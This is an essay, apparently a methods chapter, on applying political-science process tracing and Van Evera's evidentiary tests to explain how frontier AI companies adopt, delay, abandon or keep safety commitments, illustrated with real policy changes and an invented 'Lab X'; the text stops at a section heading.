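# Process tracing as a way to explain the safety decisions of frontier AI companies

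## What frontier labs have promised, and what process tracing is

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single event, such as the outbreak of a war or the passage of a law. A researcher sets out rival explanations of the event, works out what evidence to expect if each were true, and looks for that evidence in documents, testimony and the order of events. Political scientists developed the method and have mostly applied it to governments. It can also be used to study why the companies that build the most capable AI systems make promises about safety, and why they keep some of them and postpone or drop others.

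A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are all frontier labs. The term describes what a company can build, not how careful it is, and some other AI developers publish similar safety policies.

A *safety commitment* is a company's public promise to do something, or refrain from something, for safety under stated conditions. The promise has to be public because outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a private one. The conditions have to be stated because a general declaration of concern doesn't specify when the company would have to act differently.

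### What the companies promise

The best-known commitments have the form "if our models become able to do this, we will have that safeguard in place". Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that these commitments are attractive because people who disagree about whether major AI risks are imminent can still agree on what should happen if they arrive. The "if" half sets a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the company has promised a stronger safeguard or some other stated response. A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards in this way. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and calls it the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

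One threshold from OpenAI's framework illustrates the mechanism. METR, the organisation that introduced the idea of such policies, includes it in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025). OpenAI first identifies a way a model could contribute to severe harm, in which a person with only a basic technical background uses it to create a known biological or chemical threat. It then sets a threshold, called "High", which a model reaches if it gives such a person meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI tests its models for this, and the tests have to draw out the most a model can do, since a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless. If a model reaches High, OpenAI promises to apply security controls during development and not to release the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

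The safeguards are mostly engineering. In October 2024, Anthropic (2023) described its plans for a similar class of danger in its running log of policy changes. The plans included software that screens users' requests and the model's answers in real time, slower monitoring for signs of misuse, and a procedure for patching newly discovered ways around the defences. A parallel list covered protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

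In this scheme, the company writes the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold concerning the automation of AI research, but conceded that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The "then" half of the promise applies only if the company judges that the condition has been met, so a lab that finds it unmet, whether honestly or conveniently, breaks no promise. Researchers therefore sometimes need to explain the finding rather than the response to it.

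A *pause commitment* is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Meta, for instance, promises in its framework to stop development if a model reaches the company's "critical" risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Of the twelve frameworks that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares, nine include conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Anthropic gave up its own pause commitment when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Any company already has that freedom, so the clarification does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

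Companies also promise to disclose information. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a "sabotage risk report" for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one, and in February 2026 it published the report for Claude Opus 4.6. Promises of resources for safety research are vaguer. Anthropic set a goal of launching "moonshot" research projects and announced in April 2026 that it had done so. Its announcement included no budget or staff numbers, so outsiders have little to check.

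Most of these commitments began as voluntary, and many still are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so a framework that appears after such a law may be a promise, compliance, or some of each. The same report cites a study of companies' earlier voluntary commitments, which found that they had done best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. By July 2026, even the industry's leaders in safety practice were retreating from their promises, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

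### Four outcomes to explain

Explaining a lab's safety decisions requires treating four outcomes separately, because evidence that explains one may be useless for explaining another. Asking only whether the lab kept its word is too coarse to distinguish them.

A company *adopts* a commitment when it makes a promise it had not made before. An explanation then has to show why the company acted at that moment and why it chose that wording. Anthropic's first policy, for example, took effect on 19 September 2023, and an explanation has to cover why the company adopted it then, as well as why it adopted a policy at all.

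A commitment is *delayed* when the promised action or policy arrives after it was due. In a minor example from October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It said the extra time had let its teams refine their methods and had produced better evaluations. In the same update, it lengthened the interval to six months. Even in this minor case, a researcher would have to explain two decisions separately, the late delivery and the looser deadline.

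A company *abandons* a commitment when it withdraws it or rewrites it so that it no longer binds. Companies seldom use the word, so the researcher has to compare texts. Anthropic's log lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Some changes are sweeping, but others are easy to miss. Version 2.2, from May 2025, amended a footnote on which insiders the required security standard had to cover. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, while the new text excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Before asking what caused such a narrowing, the researcher has to decide whether to describe it as abandoning part of a commitment.

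Finally, a company can *act on a commitment at a cost*. This happens when the stated condition arises and the company does what it said it would do, even though it loses revenue, delays a launch or falls behind a competitor. The cost makes the case informative, because if the company would have taken the step anyway, the promise may have had no influence. Anthropic kept its word when it published the report on Claude Opus 4.6, but writing a report costs far less than holding back a finished model that customers would pay for. If the condition has not arisen, the company has only adopted the commitment, and nobody yet knows whether it would honour it.

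### Evidence from inside a case

The political scientist David Collier defined process tracing in 2011 as "the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence", which the investigator selects and analyses in the light of particular questions and hypotheses. Bennett and Checkel (2012), in *Process Tracing*, compare diagnostic evidence to the dye that doctors inject before scanning a damaged heart. The dye reveals what has been happening in the heart without affecting it. Their examples from political life are how people explain their actions in private and what they refrain from doing. Similarly, a remark in an internal message can be good evidence of why a company made a decision, even if the remark had no effect on that decision.

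This is a different kind of evidence from an entry in a data table. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, and OpenAI's entry gives an overall C, a score of 2.28, a fall from C+ since the previous winter, and grades by subject. The methodologists Henry Brady and David Collier call such an entry a *data-set observation*, meaning the scores of one case on variables measured across a whole sample. With enough cases, statistical analysis can show which features tend to go together. Nine companies are too few, because they differ in size, age, country and ownership all at once, and any of these differences might explain the grades.

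*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 49% and OpenAI 35% on governance, but Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%, although Microsoft and Amazon are large corporations with established governance functions. The paper offers three possible reasons. Governing frontier AI may require different practices from ordinary corporate governance. The older companies may not have prioritized applying their experience to their AI frameworks. Or companies with less capable models may face less outside pressure to document what they do. All three explanations fit the scores, so the scores alone can't show which is right. The paper also warns that published commitments may overstate or understate internal practice, so a company that promises little in public may have stronger internal controls than one that promises more.

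To choose among explanations like these, a researcher needs what Brady and Collier call a *causal-process observation*, an observation about the context, process or mechanism at work within a single case. For example, a data table would list Anthropic's three-day delay as "evaluation: late" whether the staff had spent the time improving their tests, as the company reported, or had been too few for the work. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations with a dated log of what the team did on those days.

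Such evidence is occasionally explicit. In a study of Norway's 2019 reform of social benefits, Pavone and Stiansen found a letter stating that policymakers had changed course because of the threat of judicial review. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) re-examined six published process-tracing studies, including one on how Wikipedia became a trustworthy source, and found evidence this explicit only in the Norwegian study. The other five relied on combinations of weaker evidence.

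Van Evera (1997) argues in *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories* that the choice of method should depend on how many cases exist and how well they are recorded. American elections are numerous and well documented, which suits statistics. The origins of a few wars, such as the two World Wars, are recorded in great depth, but the record deteriorates sharply beyond the fifteenth or twentieth war, which suits close study of a few cases. Frontier labs are also few, but the available record is shallower because much of what would explain a lab's decision is in files the company has no duty to open. Historians have also had to wait for evidence. A meeting of the Kaiser and his military leaders in December 1912, which some now regard as central to the origins of the First World War, came to light only in the 1960s.

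### Where the method comes from

The term "process tracing" began in American cognitive psychology in the late 1960s or early 1970s, where it referred to techniques for examining the intermediate steps a person takes to reach a decision. Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, borrowed it in 1979 to describe using evidence from within a historical case to test explanations of that case. The practice is far older than the name, and Bennett and Checkel find related forms of it in Thucydides.

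In 2005 Alexander George and Andrew Bennett gave process tracing its best-known image. Fifty dominoes lie flat on a table, and the first may have brought down the last, or the wind or a bump against the table may have done it. To find out, an investigator looks for evidence of what happened in between, such as whether anyone heard the dominoes fall in succession and how the fallen pieces lie. Bennett later came to think the image slightly misleading. Writing with Jeffrey Checkel, he pointed out that it suggests each step only passes on the push it received. In real cases the table may also be shaking, and a step in the middle may add force or absorb it. Applied to a company, the image would hide the fact that a legal review or board meeting between a proposal and a decision can change the decision.

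In 1997 Van Evera named four kinds of test for grading evidence, and researchers still use his names: straw-in-the-wind, hoop, smoking-gun and doubly decisive. Bennett (2010) took up these tests in *Process Tracing and Causal Inference*, a chapter on judging competing explanations in international relations, and Collier adapted Bennett's version the following year for an article with teaching exercises. Collier also insisted that careful description come first, because a researcher cannot explain how one situation led to the next without describing each accurately. For a study of a frontier lab, this means establishing which version of a policy was in force on which day.

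As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the four tests to a decision by a frontier lab, though some scholarship examines the companies themselves. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, discusses how OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and how pressure from Microsoft and the company's staff brought him back. It suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its initial commitments. In *OpenAI's Fault Lines*, Collins-Burke examines the company's unusual structure through news reports, company blogs and interviews with its representatives.

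The closest work in method is Wang's (2025) undergraduate thesis at Peking University, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*. Wang uses process tracing to examine why EU lawmakers, who had resisted heavy lobbying over the AI Act until June 2023, gave up many of their strictest rules for general-purpose models that December. Wang divides the eighteen months before the deal into three stages and compares what different companies did in each. Wang concludes that smaller European firms such as Mistral AI swayed the lawmakers where the American giants had failed, partly because they had better access to national governments and greater credibility. Wang could draw on successive legislative drafts, official statements, position papers and records of lobbying meetings, but comparable documents from inside a frontier lab are much harder to obtain.

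## Stating the decision and its rival explanations

Before asking why a company made a decision, a researcher has to establish who made it, what changed, on what date, and what the company could have done instead. News coverage rarely makes this clear. "The company weakened its safety policy" could mean that it raised a capability threshold so that fewer models reach it, kept the threshold but asked for lighter safeguards, decided to test less often (as Anthropic did when it moved from three-month to six-month intervals), or turned a promise into a goal. It could also mean that the company left the text alone and judged, on thin evidence, that a new model fell short of the threshold. Different people inside the company would want each of these. For example, an overstretched testing team has a reason to want longer intervals between tests, but it gains nothing from weaker protection of the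 model's weights.

The researcher also has to say whose decision within the company the study is about, since a board that approves a finished draft may know little about why the staff wrote it that way. The study also needs the date of the decision itself. Anthropic published its rewritten policy in February 2026, but its leaders must have chosen to give up the pause commitment some time before that. If a competitor released an unexpectedly strong model between the choice and the publication, the release can't have caused the choice, but a timeline built on publication dates would make it look like a possible cause.

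*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) suggests describing a one-off event against plausible alternatives that did not happen, since there are no other instances to compare it with. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, but it could have narrowed the commitment or kept it for another year. A model about to reach a threshold might explain why the company acted then rather than in 2027. It would not explain why the company dropped the commitment altogether, because narrowing it might also have relieved the pressure.

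Ricks and Liu (2018), in *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, go further and argue that if no other outcome was plausible, nobody made a real choice. By that standard, a large developer subject to California's Senate Bill 53 still chooses what to promise in its framework but no longer chooses whether to publish one, unless it is prepared to break the law.

Researchers have to describe the suspected cause as carefully as the outcome. One of Collier's examples is Nina Tannenwald's study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in wars after 1945. Tannenwald attributes the restraint largely to a taboo, so she had to establish that the bombings of Japan had horrified people, how widespread the horror was, and whether it amounted to a taboo. Someone who blames competition for a lab's decision likewise has to establish that a competitor was gaining on the lab, by how much, and whether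 the lab's leaders knew.

An exact description of the decision can also help identify its cause. Yafeng Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, proposes treating detailed features of an outcome as evidence of what produced it. For example, if engineers had found one test unworkable, the revised policy should replace only that test. If the company feared its competitors, the new text might tie its obligations to what competitors do. Such inferences need supporting assumptions. The second would require assuming that the company's lawyers had not removed every mention of competitors from the final wording.

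### Six explanations for a lab's decision

Bennett and Checkel warn that a study is unconvincing if it omits an explanation that readers will think of. They recommend collecting possible explanations from scholars, specialists, journalists and the participants. For a lab's decisions about its safety commitments, six explanations are almost always worth considering.

*Competition.* The company fears losing customers, staff or its technical lead to a competitor that has made no such promise.

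*The company learned that a rule was unworkable.* It tried to apply the rule and found that its tests could not settle the question, or that nobody could meet the requirement as written.

One possible explanation is that a threshold is about to bind. A model in development is close to it, so the company will soon have to make large sacrifices to keep a promise that has required none so far. This is easy to confuse with the explanation that the rule is unworkable. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds, and that remark fits both explanations.

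*Law or government pressure* changes what the company promises, through a statute, an official's threat or the prospect of a government contract. A law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to publish one and also a reason to promise less in it.

*Investors and reputation.* Investors may want faster releases or fear a scandal. Customers and prospective employees may reward a company for looking careful.

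A shift of power or personnel inside the company may explain the decision. For example, a safety lead leaves, a new executive arrives, or the board loses a fight with its chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Different people then decide how the company responds to its circumstances, even if those circumstances haven't changed.

Bennett and Checkel suggest checking a list of explanations against the main types of social explanation, which are material power, institutional constraints, and norms or legitimacy. They also suggest checking that it includes both individuals' motives and the structures around them. The six explanations cover power and institutions well but norms and beliefs poorly. For example, a lab's leaders might sincerely believe that pausing alone would make the world less safe because less careful companies would take the lead. This differs from finding a rule unworkable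 and, although it concerns competitors, from fearing lost sales. If anyone involved has offered this reason, it should have its own entry.

Experienced researchers also overlook rival explanations. Checkel once used process tracing to study how persuasion changes decision-makers' minds, and treated persuasion as a psychological process between individuals. Critics pointed out that the arguments might have worked because the wider public debate had already made them legitimate. Checkel now cites the study as an example of failing to consider a second explanation for the same outcome.

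### Turning an explanation into steps

"Competition" on its own is too vague to test as an explanation. Bennett and Checkel ask researchers to work out, for each explanation, who would have known, said and done what, and when, if it were true. The two explanations below are for the same imaginary decision, in which a lab withdraws its promise to pause.

If competition was the cause:

| Step | Trace it should leave |
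|---|---|
| A competitor catches up, or looks likely to | Release dates, test scores, lost contracts |
| The lab's managers see the promise as a handicap | Messages or briefings that link the competitor to the promise |
| Someone proposes withdrawing it | A draft or agenda item dated after the alarm about the competitor |
| The leaders approve, expecting that others would not pause | Minutes discussing competitors' conduct, or failed attempts to get them to make the same promise |
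| The lab uses its new freedom | Releases that the old policy would have held back |

If the lab had learned that the rule was unworkable:

| Step | Trace it should leave |
|---|---|
| Staff try to apply the rule | Evaluation reports with inconclusive results |
| They report the difficulty to managers | Complaints or compliance reviews, whatever competitors are doing at the time |
| The lab tries to repair the rule | New tests, narrower definitions, consultations with outside experts |
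| The repairs fail and staff draft a replacement | Drafts that describe the failure |
| The lab adopts a rule it can apply | A substitute aimed at the same danger |

Some of these traces barely help in choosing between the explanations. Both predict a draft of the new policy, so finding a draft proves little unless its date or contents favour one of them. The early steps are more useful, because concerns should first appear among people running tests if the rule was unworkable, and among people watching the market if competition was the cause. The last steps differ too, since a company that had only found its rule defective would have a reason to replace it.

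Ricks and Liu recommend drawing the steps as a diagram and marking each point where a choice or an outside event could have turned out differently. They use dashed lines for events that happened during the period but may not be part of the causal process. A competitor's launch may need a dashed line until there is some sign that the lab's leaders reacted to it.

### Where to start

Any chain of causes can be traced further back, so where a study should begin depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Bennett and Checkel note that a study of the Cuban missile crisis could begin when President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles, with the Russian Revolution of 1917, or with the conditions in which humans evolved. The first suits a researcher who wants to explain decision-making in a crisis, the second rivalry between great powers, and the third the human capacity for conflict. Similarly,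 a study of why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 could begin fairly late, but a study of why it had made a commitment it would later drop has to go back at least to its first policy, in September 2023.

Ricks and Liu advise starting the timeline when the suspected cause first appears. Six suspected causes give six possible start dates. For example, the timeline might start with a competitor's launch if the suspected cause is competition, with the first attempt to apply a rule if the cause is that the rule was unworkable, or with a resignation if the cause is a shift of power. It is safest to start at the earliest of the six dates. A timeline covering only the final month would favour explanations based on that month's events and leave out the early steps of slower ones.

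An explanation can also start too far back. Critics of the political scientist Robert Putnam objected that his account of the differences between northern and southern Italy in the late twentieth century began in the eleventh century and skipped long periods in between. A researcher who traces a lab's conduct to its founding ideals has to show how those ideals survived years of growth and staff turnover.

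A common solution is to start at a *critical juncture*, a moment when events could have gone more than one way and the path taken was hard to leave afterwards. Bennett and Checkel add that researchers should consider moments when change was possible but did not happen. Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024 and May 2025 without giving up the pause commitment. It had competitors then too, so anyone who attributes the February 2026 decision to competition has to explain what had changed by then.

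### One decision at three levels

The Cuban missile crisis is also the subject of the best-known demonstration that one decision can be explained at different levels. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison gave three explanations of why the United States responded to the Soviet missiles with a naval blockade.

Allison's first model treats the government as a *single rational actor*. Doing nothing would have looked weak and an air strike might have started a war, so a blockade was the best option. In the second model, governments act through large organisations whose *routines* limit what leaders can choose. The Air Force could not promise that a strike would destroy every missile, and the attack it had planned was much larger than the limited one some of Kennedy's advisers had in mind. Routine may also explain why the Soviet crews left their launch sites uncamouflaged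 and laid them out in a pattern that American analysts recognised. In the third model, a decision results from *bargaining between officials* with different jobs, interests and influence. The military chiefs pressed for an air strike, while Robert Kennedy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, were among those who moved the group towards a blockade.

When a lab postpones a release, a researcher using the rational-actor model would look for a comparison of options and ask whether the delay served the company's interests. A researcher using the routines model would check the testing calendar, since the launch may have slipped simply because a required evaluation takes six weeks. A researcher using the bargaining model would look for evidence of who attended the meetings, who objected, and what each side got in return for agreeing.

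Each of the six explanations can operate at more than one of these levels. Competition, for example, could work through a chief executive's calculation, through a launch schedule that staff routinely adjust when a competitor announces a model, or through a product team that uses the competitor's launch to win an argument with the safety team. A researcher who finds that the safety team objected has therefore learned something about how the company decided, but hasn't ruled out competition. Researchers can easily make the mistake of rejecting an explanation because it fails at one level when its supporters meant another.

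### When evidence for one explanation counts against another

Suppose a researcher obtains a memo in which executives worry that the pause commitment will let a competitor take the market. The memo supports the competition explanation. Whether it also counts against the explanation that the rule was unworkable depends on how the two explanations are related, which Zaks (2017) addresses in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*. Zaks argues that cases in which only one explanation can be true are exceedingly rare in social science, although most earlier guidance on process tracing assumed that every case was like this.

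Two explanations are *mutually exclusive* if accepting one means rejecting the other. For example, the leaders cannot have withdrawn the promise because of a competitor's surprise launch if they had already decided to withdraw it before the launch, so evidence for either explanation is evidence against the other.

*Teaching Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) defines rival explanations as *coincident* if each contributes to the outcome independently. The testing team may have asked for a new rule because the old one did not work, while the sales team asked for it because of a competitor. The memo would then confirm the sales team's motive but would not be evidence for or against the testing team's.

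Explanations are *congruent* when the causes they describe interact to produce the outcome. For example, the staff may have put up with a defective rule for a year, and the company replaced it only once a competitor had caught up. In that case the memo shows only part of the cause, and it would be a mistake to treat it as proof against the other part.

Zaks's fourth relation is *inclusive*, a word that in its ordinary sense suggests that one explanation contains the other. For example, investors might demand faster releases because they fear a competitor. Investor pressure would then be one of the ways competition affects the company, and evidence of the investors' demand would support both explanations.

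The relation a researcher assumes between rival explanations can change the conclusion. Zaks re-examined a well-known study of the 1898 Fashoda crisis between Britain and France and found that the same evidence could support new and sometimes contradictory conclusions. Deciding which relation holds is a judgement that, as Collier notes, depends on assumptions and background knowledge. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2022) discussed mutual exclusivity, among other issues, in *Understanding Bayesianism*, their reply to Zaks's criticism of methods that weigh evidence with probabilities.

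One remedy is to restate the explanations so that they exclude each other, as in "competition alone was enough", "the unworkable rule alone was enough" and "it took both". A memo about competitors would then be weak evidence against "it took both", while a year of complaints from the testing team would count against "competition alone". *A p-value for Process Tracing and other N=1 Studies* (2023) allows such combinations as rival explanations, but warns that the analysis becomes harder when causes converge. The combinations also multiply quickly. Six explanations make fifteen pairs, plus larger groups, so it makes sense to keep only the combinations for which the researcher can write out the steps leading to the decision.

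### Predictions made with hindsight

Companies have usually published their reasons for a decision before anyone studies it, which makes it hard to state fairly what each explanation predicts. After reading a company's blog post about an ambiguous rule, a researcher can easily conclude that the unworkable-rule explanation predicted such a post, even though a company worried about competitors might have published the same one.

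*Preregistration* helps guard against this. The researcher deposits a dated plan in a public registry before examining the evidence. For process tracing, the plan would set out the explanations, the steps in each, the documents and interviews to look for, and how each possible finding would change the researcher's mind. Readers can then see which predictions the researcher made before examining the evidence. For recent decisions by frontier labs, the protection is only partial, because the researcher has almost certainly read the announcement and the press coverage. An honest researcher would list in the plan what they had already seen and make predictions only about the rest.

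Ricks and Liu say that, before collecting data, the researcher should set out the hypotheses, a timeline, the diagram of causes, the alternative at each point, and the outcome each alternative would have led to. Registering a study publicly involves much of the same work, but they do not require it.

Bennett and Checkel offer ten rules of good practice. Four concern the explanations. Researchers should consider a wide range of them, be equally tough on all of them, work out the specific process each implies, and consider whether each ought to succeed or fail in the case at hand. Four more cover the evidence. Researchers should allow for biased sources, justify where they start, gather varied material relentlessly but justify where they stop, and compare cases when that helps. The remaining two are to stay open to unexpected findings and to accept that good process tracing is sometimes inconclusive.

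A researcher can be equally tough on every explanation without spending equal time on each, since some fail quickly. Bennett and Checkel are concerned about studies that build a detailed case for a favourite explanation and turn to its rivals only for the facts it leaves unexplained. They recommend writing down in advance what each explanation predicts, then going through the evidence for and against each.

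Qualitative researchers often discover their best hypotheses in the archive, and one who held rigidly to a registered plan might ignore a letter that pointed to a cause nobody had considered. Bennett and Checkel accept this, and even advise paying attention to the feeling of surprise. But if a letter suggests an explanation, the researcher can't count that letter as a successful prediction. The explanation has to imply something further, which the researcher then checks against evidence that played no part in suggesting it. Ricks and Liu also expect researchers to revisit their hypotheses and timelines as new data come in. A dated record of each change would let readers tell the original predictions from the later ones.

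Sealed documents give researchers an unusually good way to test an explanation, because they can predict what the documents contain before reading them. In research on international organisations, Checkel used interviews and available documents to predict how members of small groups had influenced one another, and minutes released later confirmed the predictions. Much of the evidence about frontier labs is also sealed. A researcher can write down what a lab's board minutes or internal messages should contain if competition drove a decision, and what they should contain if it did not, before a lawsuit or official inquiry makes them public.

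## The four evidentiary tests

Finding evidence that an explanation predicts can settle a question or change almost nothing, depending on two properties of the prediction. Van Evera calls these certainty and uniqueness in *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories*. A prediction is *certain* if the evidence must exist whenever the explanation is true, and *unique* if no other known explanation predicts the same evidence. Both are matters of degree.

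Van Evera illustrates the four combinations with crimes. A *hoop test* looks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true but could easily exist if it is false, such as the accused having been in the state on the day of the murder. A suspect who was elsewhere is innocent, but being in the state is little evidence of guilt, because nearly everyone there was innocent too. A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that need not exist if the explanation is true but would be very hard to account for if it were false. A person holding a smoking gun moments after a shooting is almost certainly guilty, though most murderers are never seen that way. Film from a bank's security camera that shows the robbers' faces provides a *doubly decisive test*, because it can convict or clear a suspect. A *straw-in-the-wind test* looks for evidence that need not exist if the explanation is true and might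 well exist if it is false. Most predictions that political scientists work with are of this kind.

Collier teaches the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse vanishes and its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow to the head. That night someone drugged the stable boy with opium and hid it with the curry in his mutton. Only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for the curry, so the dish is a smoking gun for the explanation that the plot began there. It also provides a hoop test that eliminates the prime suspect, Fitzroy Simpson, an outsider who had been lurking around the stables for betting information. Simpson could be guilty only if he could have drugged the boy, and he had no way of choosing the boy's supper.

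An explanation passes a test when the predicted evidence turns up and fails when it doesn't. Collier's table gives the consequences of both results, for the explanation and for its rivals:

| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Rivals, if it passes | Rivals, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Relevant, but not confirmed | Slightly weakened, not eliminated | Slightly weakened | Slightly strengthened |
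| Hoop | Relevant, but not confirmed | Eliminated | Somewhat weakened | Somewhat strengthened |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weakened, not eliminated | Substantially weakened | Somewhat strengthened |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed | Eliminated | Eliminated | Substantially strengthened |

Most evidence is too weak to justify the words "confirmed" and "eliminated." Collier concedes that social scientists can seldom eliminate an explanation for good. Beach and Pedersen argue in *Process-Tracing Methods* that no prediction about people is perfectly certain or unique, partly because any observation may be inaccurate. For example, an explanation can fail a hoop test because somebody misdated a document. The two columns on rival explanations also hold only if the explanations exclude each other.

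Few single tests are doubly decisive, but several weaker tests together can have the same effect. Holmes rules out Simpson, then rules out suicide because Straker could not have struck himself so hard. That leaves the horse, which four weaker clues also implicate. The method works in the story because there are only three possible explanations. A researcher who has ruled out one explanation for a lab's decision usually still has several left.

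### One test of each type for Lab X

Lab X, an invented company, promised in January to publish a frontier safety framework by 30 June. It launched a new product on 10 September and published the framework on 5 November, four months late. Explanation A is that the lab needed results from its model evaluations to set its capability thresholds, and the evaluations overran. Explanation B is that managers held the framework back until after the product launch because it would have required several weeks of extra checks first. In this example, A and B cannot both be true, but a third explanation, such as a slow legal review, could be right.

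B has to pass a hoop test. Managers can't have delayed the framework for a launch that nobody had planned yet, so B requires the launch plan to have existed by 30 June. If the lab's planning records show that it did, B remains possible but becomes only slightly more likely, since companies nearly always have launches planned. If they show that someone first proposed the product in August, B can't explain the missed deadline, and A becomes somewhat more likely.

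A smoking gun for B would be an email from June in which the chief executive tells the head of safety to hold the finished framework until the product is out. This would be very hard to explain if A were true, because there would have been no finished framework to hold. Finding the email would confirm B and substantially weaken A. Failing to find it would weaken B only somewhat, since the chief executive could have given the instruction in person.

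A doubly decisive test would be possible if the researcher had a full recording of the meeting at which the managers postponed publication, and knew from other evidence that they made the decision there and spoke openly. If the managers agreed to hold back a finished framework until the launch, the recording would confirm B and eliminate A. If they were waiting only for evaluation results, it would eliminate B and make A much stronger. The test depends heavily on what the researcher knows about the meeting. If the chief executive and the head of product had settled the matter privately the day before, the real reason might not come up in the meeting, and a recording that doesn't mention the product would no longer eliminate B.

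Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, points out that a doubly decisive test uses the same evidence to test each explanation separately. The researcher has to predict what the managers would have said if A were true and what they would have said if B were true, and the two predictions rest on different background knowledge.

The managers' pay could be a straw in the wind. If their bonuses depended on launching the product by the end of September, B becomes slightly more plausible and A slightly less. If they had no such bonuses, the reverse is true. Neither result is strong evidence, because managers have many other reasons to want a launch, and managers with launch bonuses can still publish a framework on time.

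Beach and Pedersen advise against relying on smoking guns such as the email, because the more distinctive a piece of evidence is, the less likely anyone is to find it, and researchers learn little from failing to find it. When they have to choose, they prefer predictions that are certain to ones that are unique. This advice is hard to follow for frontier labs, since many of the predictions that are certain concern internal records that outsiders can't see. Predictions about public dates are the main exception. If Lab X had published its framework before launching the product, B would have failed a hoop test that anyone could run.

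### What makes a test strong

Van Evera held that passing a hoop test leaves an explanation "in limbo" and that failing a smoking-gun test weakens it very little. Mahoney disagrees on both points and proposes ways to judge how much each result should count.

A hoop test is harder to pass, and passing it means more, when the evidence it requires is rare. Mahoney's example is the argument by the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen that women had unusually high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If so, women there should have been comparatively literate and long-lived. They were, and since this was uncommon in India at the time, passing the test gave the argument real support. If women had been literate and long-lived everywhere in India, passing would have meant little.

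The test of whether Lab X had planned a launch by June is similarly easy to pass. A harder hoop test for B is whether the draft framework contained a rule that would have delayed this particular product, as B requires. If this product would have needed extra work to satisfy the draft, but most of the lab's products would not, B has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. Beach and Pedersen describe such tests as smaller hoops. They add that confidence in an explanation increases with each independent test it passes, because a false explanation is unlikely to pass them all.

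Failing a smoking-gun test weakens a hypothesis more when the evidence is normally common. Drèze and Sen also considered whether people in Kerala ate too little. Widespread severe undernutrition would have proved that they did, but Kerala had comparatively little of it. Because it was common elsewhere in India, this counted heavily against the hypothesis. Suppose that a lawsuit has released every message the managers of Lab X sent that spring, and that they routinely gave orders about launches in writing. An order to hold the framework should then be easy to find, so not finding one would weaken B far more than the table suggests.

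Every test also rests on a generalisation about how people or organisations behave, and is only as strong as that generalisation. The hoop test about planning assumes that nobody delays a document for a launch they haven't thought of. This is close to a truism, and Mahoney considers truisms especially useful in process tracing because they are so hard to dispute. The smoking-gun test assumes that a chief executive who holds a finished framework until after a launch is doing so to protect the launch. If that is only usually true, for example because Lab X likes to spread out its announcements, the email no longer confirms B and becomes a straw in the wind, though perhaps a strong one. A hoop test weakens in the same way when the evidence would usually, but not always, exist if the hypothesis were true.

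Mahoney also separates evidence that something happened from evidence that it caused the outcome. An email may prove that the managers wanted the product out first without proving that this delayed the framework, since the evaluations might have overrun anyway. To link a suspected cause to an outcome, a researcher can look for a step between them. If the delay required the chief executive to withhold approval, and the chief executive would not have withheld it without the launch, then the delay required the launch. Each link is easier to check than the whole chain because the events are closer together. The sociologist Barrington Moore similarly argued that democracy in England required the disappearance of the traditional peasantry, which required the enclosure of common land.

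Some researchers doubt that the four categories are worth keeping. Fairfield (2015) describes applying them to a Chilean tax reform under President Ricardo Lagos. Opposition politicians had said that Lagos's appeal to fairness compelled the right-wing parties to accept the reform. Fairfield treated these statements as a smoking gun, because they would have been extremely surprising if the appeal had made no difference. But other evidence did not fit any of the four types, and the tests gave no clear way to combine conflicting results. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, conclude that sorting evidence into types is unnecessary, since how strongly evidence supports an explanation is always a matter of degree.

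The boundaries between the tests are artificial, which is largely why Beach and Pedersen draw the tests as regions of a continuous scale. The names are still useful when planning a search, because they prompt a researcher to consider in advance what finding nothing would mean. They get in the way when people argue over whether an email is a smoking gun instead of explaining what else could have led someone to write it.

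### When the same email is a different test

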